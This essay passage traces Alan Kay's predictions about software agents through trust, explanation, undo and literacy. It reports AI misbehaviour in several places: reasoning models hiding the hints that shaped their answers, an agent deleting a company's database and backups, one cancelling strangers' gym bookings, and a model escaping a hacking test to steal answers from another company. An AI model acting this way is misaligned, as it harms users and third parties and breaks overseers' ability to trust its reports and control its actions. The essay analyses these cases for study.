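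Kay's forecast that nobody would soon build an adult mind directly has held up well. The most determined attempt, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, began in the same year as Kay's article. Its staff spent decades writing common sense into a computer as millions of formal statements, but they did not produce an adult mind. Language models can now do much of an adult's paid work, though they acquired that ability through training.

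He was also right that nobody would soon build an infant's mind and raise it. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, and spends those years among people and things. The model is trained on text before it has any users. Its training is a little like raising a child, in that the network starts with no knowledge and its practice on tasks has something in common with play.

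Kay was wrong only in his forecast about existing techniques, unless he meant just expert systems. Neural networks had been around since the 1950s, and Paul Werbos had described the main method for training them in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made that method famous in 1986, the year the Vivarium started work at the Open School. Few people in AI took neural networks seriously in 1984, partly because of a critical book that Minsky and Seymour Papert had published in 1969. Both later advised the Vivarium. The basic techniques already existed, but they needed about three more decades, far faster computers and far more text.

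Kay might object to calling this real learning, because most language models stop changing when their training ends, while a cat keeps learning about mice for as long as it hunts them. A product built on a language model can save notes about its user and read them later, but the notes don't change the network.

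## Why Kay thought agents would be hard to trust

Kay expected even a well-made agent to cause problems. In "Computer Software" he warned that an agent would look more intelligent than it was, and that a medium as powerful as the computer could harm the people who relied on it. Five years later he added that people would care more about whether they could trust an agent than how powerful it was, and that they would be slow to use agents for work where mistakes are permanent.

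### Agents that look intelligent

A window keeps up the user illusion as long as it behaves like a sheet of paper. An agent that answers in sentences seems more like a person, so people expect it to understand whatever a person would, and the illusion breaks when it doesn't. Kay blamed this for the failure of plain-English dialogue with computers. A menu shows people what a program can do, but when they face an empty line they may ask for anything, including things the program can't handle.

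Erickson's *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* gives the example of DowQuest, a commercial system that searched the full text of more than 350 news sources and accepted questions in ordinary English. One user typed "tell me about the eruption of the alaskan volcano". DowQuest didn't try to understand the sentence. It dropped the common words and ranked articles by statistics on the rest. The first result was about a bill to limit something at the Interior Department, and the second was about the volcano. After seeing lists like this, some users decided the system was no good and never tried it again. Erickson thought this reaction was fair by the standards of ordinary software, since people should reject a spreadsheet that adds incorrectly.

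Users who stayed with DowQuest could pick a good article and ask for more like it, which was the program's best feature. But the new list began with the article they had just picked, because it was the closest match to itself. Some users expected the program to be intelligent and assumed it would never show them something they had already read if it had anything new, so they didn't look at the rest of the list.

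The cognitive scientist Donald Norman thought a human face would make this worse. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, which is about agents in general rather than Kay's, Norman (1997) pointed out that people assume that a program that recognizes spoken words also understands the language. He added that a face with suitable expressions encourages them to expect human understanding too. He saw no moral problem as long as there was no deception, but he advised designers to let users turn the face off.

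Plain-English dialogue no longer fails in the way Kay described, and a language model can easily handle the volcano question. Systems still appear more capable than they are, but the gap is harder to see. DowQuest's bad results were obviously bad, whereas a model's wrong answer can read as well as a right one.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this gap with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

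This rate shows whether users get any warning when a model can't answer correctly, but it is easily misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50 percent. It gives 5 wrong answers and declines 5 times. Another model answers only 40 correctly and has a rate of 11 percent, so it gives about 7 wrong answers, more than the first model, and declines 53 times. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a test of factual questions on which o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5 Thinking Mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their rates would be about 99 and 33 percent, so a fluent model doesn't have to give a wrong answer nearly every time it lacks the right one.

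Kay expected agents to disappoint people, and some of DowQuest's users did give up on it too early. Maes, the Media Lab professor, now worries instead about misplaced confidence, which she told Rogers leads people to trust AI answers when they shouldn't. If a model is fluent, people may go on believing it for too long.

### Trust before power

People can watch a spreadsheet work, but they often see only an agent's result and its own account of how it got there. *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents* paraphrases Kay as writing that people most want to know how trustworthy an agent is, not how powerful. The agent has to explain itself well enough for them to be confident that it is working for them and isn't an "escaped genie". Kay thought people would need good explanations no matter how they instructed the agent.

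Later research with users supported this. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008) describes a study of people testing CALO, an agent that learned from its user. The researchers identified eight themes that affected trust and concluded that an agent able to explain itself could deal with most of them.

But an explanation is a good reason for trust only if it is true. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether this reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning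 mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so detail was not a sign of honesty. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may not apply to their successors. The hints were easy to use without much reasoning, whereas on a harder task a model may have to write down the steps it depends on. Even so, the study undermines the simplest version of Kay's remedy, because an agent could explain itself fluently and still give its user the wrong reason to trust it.

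A record of what an agent did is more dependable than the agent's explanation of why it did it. Norman wanted people to be able to trace the sequence of an agent's actions and undo any they objected to. He expected people to want reports of every action at first, then to find full reports annoying as they came to trust the agent. They would still need complete reports on request, much as people like being able to check their bank records even though they seldom find an error. In a 1995 remark collected by Elon University, Maes also thought that trust had to be earned and that earning it always takes time.

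Letting the feedback fade makes sense for an agent that makes the same kinds of decision every day. It is riskier with a general-purpose agent, because success at one task may be weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. A person who has stopped reading the reports also discovers mistakes later.

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose instead to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. They describe two kinds of genie. The first, named after Dionysus, who granted King Midas's wish for a golden touch, misreads the request, like an agent that is asked for coffee and buys a coffee plantation. The second, which they call a golem, does what the user wanted but causes harm in the process, like an agent that books a seat on a full flight by breaking into the airline's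 database. Simply getting the task wrong doesn't count as genie behaviour, and neither does obeying an outsider who has tricked the agent.

To test for this, they would put an agent in an isolated copy of a real system, give it tools it could misuse, and include some tasks it couldn't complete honestly. Human judges would decide whether the agent had done what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. The scoring would weight each failure by the harm it would cause in real life, and would also penalize an agent for avoiding trouble by refusing to act or asking endless questions. Running the same model in different harnesses (the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and permissions) would show which limits prevent it from misbehaving.

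The main advantage of this kind of test over Kay's remedy is that it doesn't rely on the agent's own explanation. It is only a proposal so far, and the essay gives no formula for it. One reader objected in the comments that AI systems can already recognize when somebody is testing them, or soon will. The golem also complicates Kay's idea of a genie, because Kay feared an agent that wasn't working for its user, while a golem works for its user and causes trouble for everyone else.

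### Mistakes that people can undo

According to the same paraphrase of the 1989 chapter, Kay also predicted that agents would spread quickly into work where mistakes matter little and are easy to undo, but slowly where mistakes are difficult or impossible to undo.

Undo had long mattered to Kay. Zettler's notes on the chapter include his remark that people should be able to learn an interface by experimenting with it, which requires "really good UNDO facilities". Interface Studies' *What does undo mean for AI agents* asks how this idea applies when someone changes their mind after an agent has acted for them. Its examples are a flight booking, some emails and changes to a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is easy to restore from an earlier copy, if there is one, and the airline may refund the ticket, perhaps for a fee, but nobody can unsend an email that someone has already read.

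*Designing Agents as if People Mattered* gives several reasons why even a reversible change is harder to undo when the user didn't make it. The user may not know where to look, and may notice the change only after the clues are gone. The program may describe its action in terms the user doesn't recognize. For example, someone who wants the fourth-floor lights back on may not realize that they need to reverse the entry about a power subsystem.

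Programmers have mostly solved these problems for code. When an agent edits a program, version-control software keeps the old version and shows which lines changed. The programmer can run tests and, if the edit is bad, restore the old lines with one command. The heavy use of agents to write software fits Kay's prediction, though reversibility may not be the main reason for it. Programmers build the agents and want help with their own work, and automatic tests make it easier to train a model to write code.

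Agents have also done things that are much harder to undo. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April and deleted the company's database along with all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment, and the model escaped onto the internet and hacked into another company to steal the answers. Raghavan and Schneier point out that older software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while agents increasingly fail by continuing to do things nobody wanted.

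Kay's prediction therefore holds better for the work people choose to give agents than for the work agents end up doing. He seems to have assumed that agents would enter one kind of work at a time. But in a single session, an agent with a command line may be able to edit code, which is easy to undo, and delete a database, which may not be easy to undo.

Some designers have deliberately followed Kay's advice. In a 1997 debate with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, Maes said she worked on problems where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, she said, "it is not a big deal" (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

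Her group also built Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. A sale is harder to undo than opening a web page, so the owner set limits in advance, including the worst price the agent could accept. An agent selling a U2 album might start at $12, go no lower than $9, and have two months to find a buyer.

Many current products prompt users for approval before an important step. At its release in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did this before actions such as purchases. This lets the user make the irreversible decisions, unless they start approving requests without reading them. Norman's point about fading feedback applies here too, since people have less reason to read each request after a series of harmless ones.

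### Literacy and control

In 1984 Kay wrote that any medium powerful enough to extend people's reach can also topple their world. His remedy was computer literacy, by which he meant knowing computing well enough to read and write in it fluently and with pleasure. Knowing how to use a word processor, or even how to program, was not enough. People who were literate in this sense could shape their systems to suit their own purposes.

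Kay's 1989 chapter adds a concern drawn from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who argued that people must absorb a medium before they can get messages from it. Kay took this to mean that learning to use a tool changes the person who uses it, and he found the thought "pretty scary".

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, argued in his mid-1990s essay *Agents of Alienation* that agents would change people for the worse. He objected to the whole idea of agents, not Kay's version in particular. He argued that people defer to a program because it is supposed to be smart, then begin to think of it as a person, and eventually think of themselves as being like the program. In his view, they limit themselves to what it can represent, making themselves dumber so that it looks smart. His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He thought its users contorted themselves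 to take simple notes and favoured tasks that happened to fit a database, such as "Call Mom!"

Maes replied in the debate that this was true to some extent. She said she would never learn about car repair if she never repaired her car, but she would rather learn about something else as long as she could call a mechanic. This is a good answer for chores, since leaving repairs to a mechanic doesn't make people worse at deciding where to drive. It works less well for judgement, because someone who lets an agent choose all their news may lose practice at noticing what is missing.

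Lanier also claimed that agents exist only in their users' imagination, because a program stops being an agent once its user takes responsibility for understanding and editing what it does. This was easier to argue about the software of the 1990s than about the agent that deleted the database, which would have done so whatever anyone believed about it. But Lanier also said he would be satisfied if people could see and edit the profile that an agent kept of them, which is close to Kay's idea of literacy. Some chatbots now let users read and delete the notes the chatbot saves, although nobody can edit the underlying neural network in the same way.

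Shneiderman wanted people to stay in control by working directly. He had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces with quick, reversible actions and immediate feedback. In the debate he showed a plot of 4,700 young offenders by age and the time taken to decide on their treatment. Unexpected lines in the plot represented groups of young people whom police had brought in on the same day in drug busts, though the lines had first looked like a bug. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in a tenth of a second.

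Maes answered that Shneiderman's examples involved trained professionals and well-organized data. Most people had neither, and the web was too large and changeable to put on a screen, so they would have to delegate some of the work. She thought they could do this and still control software directly. An agent could highlight films in Shneiderman's movie browser, for example, and users should always be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, like the controls in a car engine, provided that people can still predict what will happen when they press the accelerator. By the end, they disagreed more about how much users should delegate than about what users need.

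In 2026, someone who has never programmed can describe a program to an agent and get one that works. By Kay's definition of literacy, this person can write, because they can make tools for others, but they can't read the result. If the program quietly mishandles its users' data, its owner may only be able to find out by asking an agent. People can therefore shape their systems more than they could in 1984, but they understand less of what they have made.

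It also makes it harder to decide who is to blame when something goes wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that users should answer for the plain intent of their request, but that if the system goes against the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's. Shneiderman had rejected this way of talking in 1997, saying that either programmers or operators cause computer failures, and that calling software intelligent and autonomous undermines human responsibility. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents.

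Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. When Alan Wexelblat used it to photograph one of their debates, he simply pointed it at the stage. The camera focused on a poster in the background, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought some might also belong to Wexelblat, as the user, and to the manufacturer, for a design that gave too little feedback.
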